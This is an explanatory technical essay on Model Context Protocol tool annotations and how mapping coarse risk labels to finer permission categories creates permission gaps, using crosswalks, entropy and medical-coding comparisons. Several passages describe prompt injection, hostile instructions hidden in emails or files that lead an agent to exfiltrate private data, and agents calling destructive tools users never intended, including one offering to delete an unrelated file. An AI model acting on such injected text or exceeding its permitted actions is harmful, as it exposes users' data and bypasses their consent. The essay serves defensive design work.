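# How safety-relevant detail is lost when coarse risk labels on AI agents' tools are mapped to fine permission categories

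## Tools, risk labels and permission categories

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as searching a mailbox, editing a file or booking a flight. Each operation the model can call is a tool. Before a tool runs, software has to determine whether it can run immediately, needs a person's approval or must be blocked. That decision can rest on a short risk label that comes with the tool, such as "read-only" or "destructive". The people who set the rules often need finer permission categories, such as reading private data, sending, paying or deleting. Mapping the labels to these categories can lose detail that matters for safety.

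Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a mailbox. The model first calls a tool named `search_emails`. The application the user is working in receives the call before the mail service does, looks up the tool's declaration and finds "read-only". If its developers set it up that way, it runs the search without asking anyone. The model then calls `delete_email` on forty old newsletters. Because that tool is declared "destructive", the application shows a dialog and waits for the user to respond. The search may have exposed private correspondence to the model, but its "read-only" label would fit a weather lookup equally well.

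### Who does what in a tool call

Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. The announcement of its July 2026 revision reported close to half a billion downloads a month for the project's main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In MCP, a server is the program that offers tools, here the mail tools. The host is the application that runs the model and forwards its calls. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), a study of how people come to approve destructive tool calls, gives coding assistants and chat applications as examples of hosts. The host contains one client for each server, a connector that carries messages between the two. MCP's documents often assign duties to "clients" that the host has to carry out, such as showing a dialog.

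The host first requests the server's list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, description and schema of expected inputs, along with any risk labels the server's author wrote. The model then picks a tool and fills in the arguments. The host forwards the call, the server executes it, and the host passes the result back to the model, which may then choose another tool.

The host can ask the user before it forwards a call. The server can also ask, through a request that the host relays to the user, but only if the host supports such requests. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing security policies and consent requirements. How it does so is largely up to its developers. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's section on tools, recommends but does not require that a human always be able to deny a call, and the protocol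 prescribes no particular form of interaction.

The check matters even when the server and the host are honest. *When Neither Side Confirms* assumes that they are, and that the model may still call a destructive tool the user never intended, because it misread the task or followed instructions that an attacker had planted in some text (prompt injection). In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out that an inbox an agent reads is also a source of hostile instructions in the message bodies. They hold that authorization should happen at each tool call, including low-risk reads.

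### The four MCP hints

MCP's official term for risk labels is "tool annotations". The March 2025 revision introduced them, with a display title and four yes-or-no fields. Model Context Protocol's *mcp_types*, the reference for the official Python SDK, covers the July 2026 revision and defines the four fields as follows.

| Hint | Meaning if true | Meaning if false | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | The tool may modify it | false |
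| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive updates | The tool makes only additive updates | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | Repeating it may have further effects | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with an open world of outside entities, as web search does | Its domain is closed, as with a memory tool | true |

The second and third hints apply only when `readOnlyHint` is false. Four yes-or-no fields have sixteen combinations, but this condition leaves ten that differ in meaning, two for read-only tools (open or closed world) and eight for the rest. Every tool a server offers, from a calculator to a bank transfer, falls into one of those ten classes.

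Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which lists the changes in the July 2026 revision, doesn't mention the four hints. The project's roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026) targets 30 March 2027 for the next release, and the hints may change later. The charter of a Model Context Protocol interest group counts six separate proposals on annotations, and the group's job includes assessing whether the four current hints are adequate.

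All four hints are optional. The census in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) found at least one hint on 74.0% of 98,291 tools. Where a hint is missing, its default applies, so a tool with no hints counts as one that may modify things, may do so destructively, may not be safe to repeat and may reach outside entities. According to a post on the Model Context Protocol blog, the hints were made optional to keep the work of writing a server small, and the defaults were made cautious to allow for missing hints.

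`openWorldHint` is the hardest of the four to define. According to the same post, "external" can mean anything outside a company's network or anything beyond the user's own machine, depending on where the server runs. A mail tool, for example, works with a mailbox that belongs to one user and is in that sense closed, but strangers write much of what is in it. The post advises treating whatever counts as external for a given tool as possibly untrusted content.

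The word "hint" is deliberate, since the specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The Python reference adds that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from an untrusted server. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked what a client could do with a flag it cannot trust. Basil Hosmer, another participant, wanted clients to ignore such flags when the server is untrusted. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, the compromise was to let each client decide how much weight to give a hint, based on the information it has about the server. The post also warns against relying on hints for guarantees. Network controls or a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, should be used to stop a tool from leaking data.

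### Policies and permission categories

A policy is a set of rules for what an agent may do. In its simplest form, it assigns one of three decisions to each class of action, called a permission category: allow (the call runs), ask (a person must approve it first) or never (the host refuses it). The user with the untidy mailbox might allow the agent to look up public information and create folders, require approval before it reads private data or sends or deletes anything, and forbid it to make payments.

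The categories in such a policy follow what the user cares about, which is mostly consequences such as who learns something, what leaves the account and what can't be undone. The four hints address different questions. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, three of them mostly help a client decide whether to ask for confirmation before a call, while `openWorldHint` also concerns what the output might contain. In one of the post's examples, a client might skip the confirmation dialog for a tool marked `readOnlyHint: true`. No hint records whether the data a tool reads are private or whether a call costs money.

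### Two translations

Two steps, performed by different people, connect a tool's effects to the policy's decision. First, the server author assigns the tool a risk label based on its real effects. The author knows the code but usually not the policies of the people who will use the server. Then the host's developer, or whoever configures the host, maps the label to a permission category. That person knows the policy but may never have seen the code. The label is often the only structured statement of risk that passes between them, so if it omits a detail, the second person has to find that detail elsewhere or guess.

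A crosswalk is a table or rule that translates the terms of one classification into those of another. For example, "Read-only tools go in the category that needs no approval" is a one-line crosswalk. Entries can be wrong in several ways, and three terms for these errors recur in the subject.

A many-to-one mapping translates several distinct source terms into the same target term. This happens in the first translation, from a tool's effects to its risk label. For example, looking up the weather and searching private mail are different effects, but both become `readOnlyHint: true`.

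In a one-to-many mapping, one source term has several possible targets. A tool labeled `readOnlyHint: true` may belong under "reading public information" or "reading private data", and the host can't tell which from the label. The server's author merged these two kinds of reading under one label, and the host's developer now has to separate them without the information needed to do so.

A no-match is a source term that has no counterpart in the target classification. For example, `idempotentHint: true` is a no-match because the mailbox policy has no category for actions that are safe to repeat. This loss is harmless, since the hint is mainly useful for deciding whether to retry a failed call. A missing term can matter a great deal in the other direction, from effects to labels. None of the four hints covers spending money. A tool that spends money still has a value for each hint, by declaration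 or by default, so no field is left blank to show the host that something is missing.

Medical coding and ontology matching are useful comparisons because people in both fields have translated between classifications of unequal detail for decades. Health services use crosswalks to convert diagnosis records from one coding system to another, often from a shorter list of codes to a much longer one. Ontology matching, a branch of computer science, finds corresponding terms in two ontologies, which are formal catalogues of concepts and the relations between them. Researchers in both fields have measured the errors, for example by comparing a crosswalk's output with what human coders assign or with a reference set of correct matches. Risk labels for agent tools have existed only since 2025 and have no comparable record.

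### False labels and coarse ones

A risk label can be false or too coarse, and the two failures need different remedies. A false label misstates what the tool does, as in the Model Context Protocol blog's example of a server that declares `readOnlyHint: true` but deletes the user's files. Such mismatches can be unintentional. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) examines tools whose written descriptions do not match their code, and advises developers to maintain the description together with the implementation. A risk label can become outdated in the same way when a developer adds a write operation to a tool that used to only read.

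The `readOnlyHint: true` label on `search_emails` is accurate, since the search changes nothing in the mailbox, but it is too coarse for a policy that separates private data from public. MCP's rule about trusted servers doesn't help here, because it addresses false labels. Even if a host's developers have vetted the mail server and found every label accurate, the host still cannot tell from this label whether the tool reads private data.

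Some labels are true under one reading of the term and false under another. The specification contrasts destructive updates with additive ones, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines `destructiveHint` as marking irreversible actions. Sending an email adds a message, so a server's author who follows the specification can reasonably set the hint to false. But sending an email is also irreversible in most circumstances, and a host developer who has learned the other definition will take false to mean that the action can be undone. The email is then sent on a mistaken assumption, even though neither person was careless.

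### Permission gaps and over-restriction

The final decision about a call can be wrong in two ways. One is a permission gap, which occurs when an action runs without the check that the policy requires for its permission category. In the mailbox example, the policy is to ask before the agent reads private data. The host's crosswalk maps every read-only tool to "allow", so the host runs `search_emails` without asking the user. This happens even though the label is accurate and the host applies its rule correctly.

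Over-restriction, the opposite error, occurs when the host blocks an action or asks the user to approve it, although the policy would have allowed it. Suppose the mail server also offers `create_folder` and its author wrote no labels for it. By default the tool counts as possibly destructive, so a host that follows the defaults interrupts the user to approve the creation of an empty folder. One such interruption is minor, but the burden grows with repetition, and the Model Context Protocol blog reports that developers of autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing instead.

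Both terms describe a decision relative to a policy. If the user had been willing to let the agent read private mail without asking, the same search with the same label would have left no gap. An audit therefore cannot count permission gaps from labels alone. It also needs the policy and the rule the host uses to map labels to the policy's categories. Losing detail does not always cause an error. If the policy gives two merged categories the same decision, the host decides correctly without knowing which category applies.

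## How a coarse label loses the detail a permission decision needs

A small example shows how many errors a coarse label causes and how many of them a better rule could avoid. Suppose an agent has ten tools, each accurately labelled as read-only, additive write or destructive. These labels are simplified versions of MCP's hints. The policy differs slightly from that of the user with the untidy mailbox in that it forbids deletion and lets the agent pay if the user approves.

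| Tools | True category | Label | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_weather`, `search_web` | Reading public data | Read-only | Allow |
| `search_emails`, `read_bank_records` | Reading private data | Read-only | Ask |
| `create_folder`, `create_note` | Creating items | Additive write | Allow |
| `send_email` | Sending | Additive write | Ask |
| `pay_invoice` | Paying | Additive write | Ask |
| `delete_email`, `delete_file` | Deleting | Destructive | Never |

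The host can decide from the destructive label alone, because both tools that carry it need the same decision. Each of the other two labels covers two tools that should run without approval and two that need it.

### Why every rule errs

Each tool t has a true permission category r(t) and a label l(t). The correct decision is policy(r(t)). The host does not have r(t), so it applies some rule d to the label and gets d(l(t)).

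`get_weather` and `search_emails` have identical labels, so d returns the same decision for both. The policy requires "allow" for `get_weather` and "ask" for `search_emails`, so the host gets at least one of them wrong.

The argument holds for any d that reads only the label, whether d is a lookup table, a long program or a language model. Choosing at random doesn't help. If the host allows read-only calls with probability q and asks otherwise, it is right about the weather call with probability q and about the mail call with probability 1 − q, so it still makes one error on average across the pair.

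If all the tools that share a label need the same decision, however, the host can attach that decision to the label without making errors. "Additive write" covers both sending and paying, but this policy requires the host to ask before either, so the host doesn't have to tell them apart. If the user later forbids payments, it will have to, even though the tools and labels are the same.

A rule makes the fewest errors when it gives each label the decision that its tools most often need. Even then, it is wrong about two read-only tools and two additive-write tools, though it is right about all the destructive ones. Every rule is therefore wrong about at least four of the ten tools, and the host's developer can only choose which kind of error to make.

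| Read-only | Additive write | Permission gaps | Needless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Allow | 4 | 0 |
| Allow | Ask | 2 | 2 |
| Ask | Allow | 2 | 2 |
| Ask | Ask | 0 | 4 |

The most lenient rule lets the agent search mail, read bank records, send messages and pay invoices without asking anyone, and the most cautious one makes the user approve a weather lookup. The first error is more serious. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, points out that labeling a dangerous tool as harmless may let it bypass a rule, while the opposite mistake usually causes an unnecessary prompt or block. *When Neither Side Confirms* calculates that hosts could stop most unapproved destructive calls by prompting for every tool not labeled safe, but would then also prompt for most of the harmless tools in its sample.

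Real MCP servers can declare more than three labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives sending an email as an example of what `openWorldHint` marks, so a host that also read this hint might distinguish `send_email` from `create_folder`. The same argument would then apply to the finer classes, since sending an email and making a payment would probably still share one.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* applies similar reasoning to an agent that calls a payment tool and receives no acknowledgment. The software has the same evidence whether or not the payment went through, but the two cases call for different responses. Paying again risks paying twice, assuming success risks leaving the invoice unpaid, and requesting a refund may return money that nobody had paid. The tool's interface has to supply evidence of what happened, since better retry logic does not solve the problem.

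### Tools with several categories

Many tools have more than one effect. A `forward_email` tool, for example, reads private mail and sends it to someone. For such a tool, r(t) is a set of categories, and the correct decision is the strictest one the policy assigns to any of them, with "never" above "ask" and "ask" above "allow". The strictest decision should apply because the call produces all of its effects together. If a tool saves a copy of a message to an archive and deletes the original, permission to create items does not cover the deletion, so this policy forbids the call.

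Yan built a permission system in which a language model assigns each tool one or more action types, along with labels for how sensitive the data is and whether the action affects anyone besides the user. Reading a bank record counts as both a read and access to financial data. When several of the user's rules match a call, the most restrictive one applies.

The argument about pairs of tools still applies. If two tools share a label but their strictest decisions differ, any rule based only on the label is wrong about at least one of them. A crosswalk may also lose detail by recording only a tool's main action. Filing `forward_email` under "sending" alone makes no difference here, because the policy requires a check for both sending and private reading. Under a policy that allows sending but forbids private reading, the same entry would let the agent forward private mail to anyone without a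 check.

### Measuring what a label leaves open

An error count requires a policy. Entropy, a measure from information theory, describes how ambiguous a label is without one. It expresses uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Roughly speaking, the entropy of an unknown is the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions one needs to find it out. If category c has probability p(c), the formula is

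H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

A tool picked at random from the ten has a 0.2 probability of being in each of four categories, and a 0.1 probability each of being in sending or paying. The entropy of its category is therefore 4 × 0.2 × log₂ 5 + 2 × 0.1 × log₂ 10, or about 2.52 bits.

Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains after learning something else, here the tool's label. A read-only tool is equally likely to read public or private data, which leaves 1 bit. An additive write has a one-half chance of creating an item and a one-quarter chance each of sending and paying, which leaves 1.5 bits. A destructive tool has only one possible category, which leaves 0 bits. Weighted by the share of tools with each label, the average is 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.00 bit. The label therefore removes about 1.52 of the original 2.52 bits of uncertainty.

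Part of that remaining bit is the difference between sending and paying, which this policy doesn't need. The label leaves only 0.80 bits of uncertainty about the correct decision. A rule that uses only the label can be error-free exactly when that uncertainty is zero, but calculating it requires the policy.

### Why later steps cannot restore the detail

A label may go through more than one translation before anyone makes a decision. Suppose a gateway, a program that relays calls between host and server, supports only two classes, READ and WRITE. It converts read-only to READ and merges the other two labels into WRITE. READ still leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about a tool's permission category. WRITE covers two creation tools, two deletion tools, one sending tool and one payment tool, so it leaves about 1.92 bits. The average uncertainty rises from 1.00 to about 1.55 bits.

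The host can no longer identify the two deletion tools with certainty. Any rule is now wrong about at least six of the ten tools, up from four. If the host refuses every WRITE call, the agent cannot create a folder. If it asks about every WRITE call, the user can approve a deletion that the policy forbids. In a simulated day that Yan designed, an agent offered to permanently delete an old work timesheet, which was not part of its task. Of the 29 participants who saw this prompt because they had set deletion to "ask", 17 approved it.

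The host cannot recover the detail with a table that expands WRITE into the finer categories. The table can output "deleting", but it receives the same input for all six tools and has no basis for giving them different answers. The general result is the data processing inequality. If each step in a chain uses only the output of the step before it, later steps cannot reduce uncertainty about the original.

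A theorem named after the statistician David Blackwell extends this from uncertainty to the quality of decisions. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues explain the easier half of the proof in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (2017). Someone with the finer signal can always coarsen it and then follow whatever rule the holder of the coarser signal would have used. The finer signal therefore never leads to worse results if it is used well, whatever the outcomes are worth. A gateway that passes along the original hints with its READ and WRITE classes gives the host at least as good a basis for its decisions as one that passes along only the classes.

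The theorem ranks two signals only if one is a processed version of the other. It does not determine whether a coarse label that server authors assign correctly is better than a fine one that they often get wrong. That depends on which mistakes they make and how serious those mistakes are.

A host that also reads a tool's description or inspects the arguments of a call has more information than the label provides, so it may be able to separate tools that the label merged. A mapping from the label alone cannot do this, just as a medical crosswalk, according to official guidance, cannot add specificity that the original medical code lacks.

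Yan tested how well expansion works on real tools. Three people independently labeled 120 tools from MCP servers by action type. One automatic method assigned each tool a broad read, write or admin scope, like the permissions an app requests when a user connects an account, and then expanded that scope into action types. It reproduced the full set of human labels for 16.7% of the tools. It matched the main action for 75.8%, so most of its failures involved the additional actions. A language model that read each tool's name, description and input schema matched the full set for 72.5%.

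The comparison slightly favors the model because Yan had used 20 of the tools to refine its instructions, but the model still matched 69.0% of the other 100. Some of the scope method's errors may come from choosing the wrong scope. The sample deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so these rates don't describe tools in general.

### Entropy in medical coding

In *Leveraging Shannon Entropy to Validate the Transition between ICD-10 and ICD-11*, Chen, Zhang and Zhu (2018) used entropy to find the difficult parts of the mapping between two revisions of the International Classification of Diseases before the changeover. Their "uncertainty rate" for a code with M equally likely counterparts in the new revision is log₂ M, so a code with one counterpart scores zero and a code with two, such as I25.1, scores 1 bit. Of 377,589 coded records, 86.21% scored between 0 and 0.5 bits.

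Niyirora (2021), in *Entropic measures of complexity in a new medical coding system*, developed the idea further for the United States' 2015 change of coding systems. The change replaced about 14,500 diagnosis codes in the old system (ICD-9-CM) with about 69,800, and about 4,000 procedure codes with about 72,000. Official mapping files listed the candidate codes in both directions. Some old codes correspond to a combination of several new ones, so simply counting candidates can mislead. Niyirora therefore counted the valid ways of expressing each old code in the new system and took the logarithm of that number. A separate measure adds up the variation at each character position of the candidate codes to indicate how much detail is needed from the medical record.

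In the preprint *Entropic Measures of Complexity in a New Medical Coding System* (2020), Niyirora works through code 00.52, for implanting or replacing an electrode in the veins of the heart's left ventricle. The mapping file has eight entries for it. A coder can use any of three codes alone or combine either of two codes with any of three others, which gives nine valid representations and an entropy of log₂ 9, about 3.17 bits. This is close to the 3 bits that counting the eight entries would give. The character measure gives 4.26 bits.

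For other codes, counting candidates gives a very different entropy from counting valid combinations. Pelvic evisceration, the surgical removal of the pelvic organs, has 16 candidates but only two valid combinations, so its entropy is 1 bit instead of 4. One pacemaker procedure also has 16 candidates but 216 valid combinations, so its entropy is almost 8 bits.

The averages depend heavily on the direction of the mapping. The figures here are Niyirora's results for the number of valid representations.

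| Mapping | Codes | Mean entropy (bits) | Maximum (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures, old to new | 3,672 | 3.03 | 13.53 |
| Procedures, new to old | 71,924 | 0.25 | 7.50 |
| Diagnoses, old to new | 14,567 | 0.30 | 9.06 |
| Diagnoses, new to old | 69,823 | 0.07 | 3.58 |

Translating a few old procedure codes into many new ones left about 3 bits of uncertainty on average, equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely options. Translating in the opposite direction usually left little to decide. A host that maps a handful of risk labels to finer permission categories is translating in the harder direction. An average can also hide the worst cases. At least three quarters of the diagnosis codes scored zero bits in both directions, but one old code scored above 9.

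These averages leave out the codes with no match in the new system, although Niyirora counts a no-match as data loss. Doing the same in an audit of agent tools would make the average look better by leaving out the tools whose effects the crosswalk misses completely. Niyirora also assumed, without testing, that codes with higher entropy cause more coding errors. This assumption can fail if the medical records are already complete or if experienced coders know how to handle the complexity. Entropy therefore gave hospitals a list of codes to check, and Niyirora recommends reviewing actual medical records to see whether those codes are difficult in practice.

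### Ambiguity is not harm

Niyirora advises weighting each code by how often a facility uses it, so that a hospital that never performs heart transplants does not spend time training for them. Weighting by frequency in a permission system can hide the calls that matter most. Suppose the agent makes 200 public reads and 4 private ones in a week. Weighted by calls, the read-only label leaves about 0.14 bits of uncertainty about whether a read is public or private, which makes the label look almost unambiguous. A host that allows every read-only call still lets the agent read private data four times without asking.

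Entropy also ignores which categories a label mixes. Suppose someone relabels the ten tools as "routine" (public reads and creation), "sensitive" (private reads, sending and paying) and "destructive" (deletion). The groups again contain four, four and two tools, and the remaining uncertainty about the category is again exactly 1.00 bit. But the host can now follow the policy without error, whereas the original labels made at least four errors unavoidable.

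A less ambiguous signal can lead to worse decisions. Rauh and colleagues construct an example with three possible states and two signals about them. One signal leaves about 0.91 bits of uncertainty about the state, and the other leaves 1.25. The less ambiguous signal has an expected payoff of only 3/8, compared with 1/2 for the other, because it is especially good at identifying a state in which the choice of action doesn't affect the payoff.

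Researchers who study information leaks deal with this problem by stating what each outcome is worth. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) uses gain functions, which specify how much an attacker benefits from each action for each possible value of a secret. Shannon entropy, the measure used so far, is one special case.

A harm-weighted count applies the same idea to permission errors. Suppose a needless prompt counts as 1 point, an unapproved private read as 5, an unapproved email as 10 and an unapproved payment as 20. If each tool runs once, allowing both mixed labels scores 2 × 5 + 10 + 20 = 40 points, while asking about both scores 4. Now suppose the agent also creates 20 items, sends 5 emails and makes 1 payment in the week with 204 reads.

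| Label | Cost of allowing | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | 4 private reads × 5 = 20 | 200 public reads × 1 = 200 |
| Additive write | 5 emails × 10 + 1 payment × 20 = 70 | 20 creations × 1 = 20 |

For additive writes, asking still adds fewer points than allowing. For reads, asking now adds ten times as many points as allowing, but the host still may not simply allow them, because the user's policy requires a prompt before private reads whatever the points total. The count is more useful for deciding which label to split first. If a host allows both labels, splitting additive write removes 70 points of harm, compared with 20 for splitting read-only. If it asks about both, splitting read-only saves 200 needless prompts a week, compared with 20 for splitting additive write.

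The weights are open to dispute. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) rates tools on a five-level scale that could be a starting point. It places access to sensitive data on level three, above harmless reads and below irreversible actions. But the levels are only ranks, so a level-four action is not necessarily twice as bad as a level-two action.

People also disagree with such rankings. In a survey of software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Participants in Yan's study, which excluded people who work in the software industry, set 16 "never" rules. Ten concerned private information, more than spending, sending and deleting combined. A count that weights a payment four times as heavily as a private read would probably not reflect the wishes of the people who set those ten rules.

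## What the declared labels on agent tools leave out

Every tool in the ten-tool example had an accurate label, but many tools on real servers have none. Two measurements from the summer of 2026 differ widely on how many, mainly because they cover different servers.

### How many tools carry labels

The census in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* draws on the official MCP registry, a public list that held 18,688 distinct servers on 27 July 2026. It leaves out about half of them, which had no remote address, because examining them would have meant installing and running their code. The researchers asked each of the other 9,234 for its list of tools, without logging in or calling any tool. Of these, 4,838 listed at least one tool, and together they listed 98,291.

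The census recorded each hint as true, false or absent. All four hints were present on 61.7% of the tools, but much of this comes from one publisher, Pipeworx, which supplies 45.0% of the tools and fills in all four hints on every one. Among other publishers' tools, 52.8% have at least one hint and 30.3% have all four.

Each of the four hints can take three values, which gives 81 possible combinations. Of these, 66 occur among the tools, but the three most common cover 75.8% of the tools. The most common (read-only, non-destructive, safe to repeat, open-world) is largely Pipeworx's template. It covers 39.9% of all tools but only 7.3% of those from other publishers, whose tools most often have no hints at all (47.2%).

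`destructiveHint` has a value on 65.8% of the tools, but on most of these `readOnlyHint` is true, so the destructive hint doesn't apply. Only 12.9% of all tools have a `destructiveHint` value that applies, and only 3.1% are declared destructive. Leaving out Pipeworx barely changes these two figures (11.7% and 3.2%). Roughly three quarters of the applicable values therefore declare a tool non-destructive. A host that follows the defaults also has to treat the 26.0% of tools without any hints as possibly destructive, about eight times the share declared destructive.

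Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, studied servers that run on the user's own machine. He drew 400 at random from 7,258 such servers published on npm, a repository of JavaScript packages, and tried to start each one once, without credentials or repairs. Of these, 195 responded. They offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no hints. Seventy-two servers labeled every tool, 122 labeled none, and one offered no tools. An earlier run had found four partly labeled servers among 214. Afsar reports this difference but does not explain it.

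Without Pipeworx, the share of unlabeled tools in the census rises from 26.0% to 47.2%, which closes most of the gap with the 58.8% in the random draw. The remaining 12 points may reflect a real difference between remote and local servers, but chance could also explain much of the gap. One server in the random draw offers 300 of the 2,766 tools. Because a server's tools are either all labeled or all unlabeled, its author's choice alone moves the result by almost 11 points.

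Popular servers are not reliably better labeled. In a separate set of 24 well-known servers, Afsar found that 41.5% of the tools had no hints. But *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found annotations on only 325 of 1,856 tools from 100 servers selected partly by GitHub's popularity ranking, which leaves 82.5% without any. All these rates are based on the tools that servers offer. The share of unlabeled calls could be much lower if agents mostly call tools from a few well-labeled servers.

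### Distinctions without a hint

Even if every tool were labeled accurately, the labels would leave out much of what a permission policy needs. Microsoft, for example, worked around one omission by adding a "Secret" label to its Azure MCP Server, which gives agents access to its cloud services. Microsoft's *What are the Azure MCP Server tools?* explains that the label marks tools whose output might include passwords or keys, and that the server asks for the user's consent before running them. A host built for the four standard hints won't recognize this label. The label is also narrower than the distinction between private and public data, because most private letters, for example, don't contain passwords.

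The hints don't cover spending either. A payment adds a transaction to an account, much as `create_note` adds a note. Anthropic's Claude applications use the hints to decide which tools can run without confirmation. The company avoids part of the problem by excluding servers that transfer money or other financial assets from its directory of MCP servers.

Reversibility is harder to describe with a single yes-or-no field. Deleting a message, for example, can be reversible if the user can restore it from the trash. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* lists eight capabilities that software needs from tools to keep failed or canceled work from leaving unwanted effects. The hints express none of them fully. They don't indicate whether an undo operation exists or how to check that a call took effect. Even a successful undo may come too late, since a supplier may act on an agent's offer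 before the agent withdraws it.

The hints also don't identify whom a tool call affects. Adding a dentist's appointment to the user's calendar and inviting twenty colleagues to a meeting both create a calendar entry. `openWorldHint` might distinguish the two, but only if the server's author takes "open world" to mean other people.

Sometimes a label can't be precise because the tool's effect depends on the arguments of the call, and the server declares the label before the model chooses them. For example, a tool named `api_request` might read a record when its method argument is GET and delete one when it is DELETE. If the label covers the worst case, every read triggers a needless prompt. Otherwise, the label is false for some calls. Anthropic rejects such tools from its directory and requires developers to split reading from writing, ideally with separate tools for creating, updating and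 deleting.

Splitting a tool works when a few operations account for the difference in risk. It is less practical when the risk depends on the recipient or the amount. `send_email` may send a reminder to the user or a contract to a stranger, and `pay_invoice` may pay 5 euros or 50,000. Tools that run database queries or shell commands are even harder to split, because the argument is a small program.

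At StackOne, a company that connects agents to business software, tools with different effects can end up with the same hints. *MCP Tool Annotations* (2026) says that StackOne's developers assign each action one or more of five effects: read, write, delete, search or execute. Software then sets `readOnlyHint` to true if every effect is read or search, and `destructiveHint` to true if any effect is delete. Taken literally, this rule would mark a `run_query` tool with only the "execute" effect as non-destructive, even if the query deletes a table. Developers can override the result by hand. A host that receives only the computed hints can't tell writing from executing, even though StackOne's own records distinguish them.

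### Two meanings of "destructive"

MCP contrasts destructive updates with additive ones, so an author can truthfully mark a tool that sends mail or money as non-destructive. Microsoft similarly counts a tool as destructive if it might delete or modify existing resources, and Anthropic requires the label on tools that modify or delete data.

Other definitions depend on whether the user can undo the action. OpenAI's *Build an MCP server* tells developers to set the hint when a tool can have effects that are irreversible or hard to reverse. Yet OpenAI's *Reference*, also written for developers whose tools run in ChatGPT, applies it to deleting or overwriting user data. To cover serious harm, *When Neither Side Confirms* counts a tool as destructive if some call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

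Two ordinary actions show how much the choice matters. The table applies each definition literally.

| Definition | Changing a contact's phone number | Sending an email |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | Destructive | Not destructive |
| Microsoft | Destructive | Not destructive |
| Anthropic | Destructive | Not destructive |
| OpenAI, server guide | Depends on whether the old number is recoverable | Destructive |
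| OpenAI, reference | Destructive | Not destructive |
| StackOne | Not destructive | Not destructive |
| *When Neither Side Confirms* | Depends on whether the old number is recoverable | Destructive |

Published labels vary in the same way. Glama, a directory of MCP servers, lists a send-email tool that its author marked as destructive. Microsoft marks its tools for sending emails and text messages as non-destructive, which fits Microsoft's definition of that term, but the same page also marks them as read-only. Microsoft defines a read-only tool as one that makes no change to its environment, so the label is false unless "environment" excludes the recipient's inbox. A host that skips confirmation for read-only tools would send the message without asking the user.

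Some labels are too strict. Microsoft marks the creation of an empty storage container as destructive, although this only adds a resource. DaleSeo's *Set destructiveHint in tool annotations* describes a change to an MCP server for GraphQL, a language for querying and modifying data. The change marks every operation that modifies data as destructive, even if it is additive. This is cautious, but it makes `destructiveHint` the reverse of `readOnlyHint`, so `destructiveHint` gives the host no additional information.

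The disagreement also affects how auditors count errors. *When Neither Side Confirms* treats tools as wrongly labeled if they meet its broad definition but declare `destructiveHint: false`. A mail-sending tool in that group is correctly labeled under the specification's definition. An audit that uses the broad definition will therefore report some coarse labels as false, and tool developers could correct them only by departing from the specification.

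Even a written definition leaves borderline cases. Two language models that classified tools for the study agreed on whether a tool was destructive 89% of the time, and on what kind of confirmation it had 95% of the time. Two people then checked 60 of the tools and were sure whether 56 of them were destructive. They agreed with the models' final label on 51 of those 56. The models had labeled the other five destructive, but the people considered their actions reversible or harmless.

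### Where the open world begins

Server authors disagree even more about `openWorldHint`. *Tool Annotations*, from the sales software company Outreach, defines an open-world tool as one that reaches systems beyond the MCP server. Outreach marks all its tools as open-world because they connect to its own backend. StackOne also sets the hint to true on every tool, but because its tools call other companies' services.

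OpenAI's server guide instead lets developers mark a tool as closed-world if it works only within a bounded private account or workspace, even if another company hosts the service. In the guide's example, a tool that lists a user's projects is closed-world. Under Outreach's definition, the same tool would be open-world if the projects were stored on a separate backend. OpenAI's rules for submitting apps are hard to reconcile with the guide because they require the open-world hint on tools that interact with external systems or accounts.

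Tools for the same service can have opposite labels. Microsoft marks its tools for Azure Storage, which keeps files in Microsoft's cloud, as closed-world. StackOne's general rule makes its tools for Azure Blob Storage, the part of the service that holds files, open-world. Both labels are defensible, because Microsoft's describes a bounded set of resources and StackOne's describes a connection to an outside provider.

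A host that applies the same rule to both labels will get different results for similar operations. Model Context Protocol gives "open-world tools are blocked in sessions that have accessed private data" as an example of a rule a policy engine could enforce. With StackOne's labels, this rule would block an agent that had read a private file from reading a second file, but with Microsoft's labels it would allow the second read, even if a stranger had written the second file and hidden instructions for the agent in it.

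The hint combines whether outsiders can receive data through the tool with whether they can influence what it returns, and a permission policy may need to separate the two. A mailbox search returns text that outsiders wrote but normally sends them nothing. A tool that posts to a public forum and returns only a confirmation does the opposite. One yes-or-no field can't distinguish these cases, even if every author agreed on what counts as the open world.

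### Risk from combinations of tools

A permission category usually describes one action, but some harms require several tools. The software developer Simon Willison identified three conditions that together make data theft possible: the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside world. As Model Context Protocol explains, an attacker who controls one message or web page can then use prompt injection to make the agent find private data and send it out.

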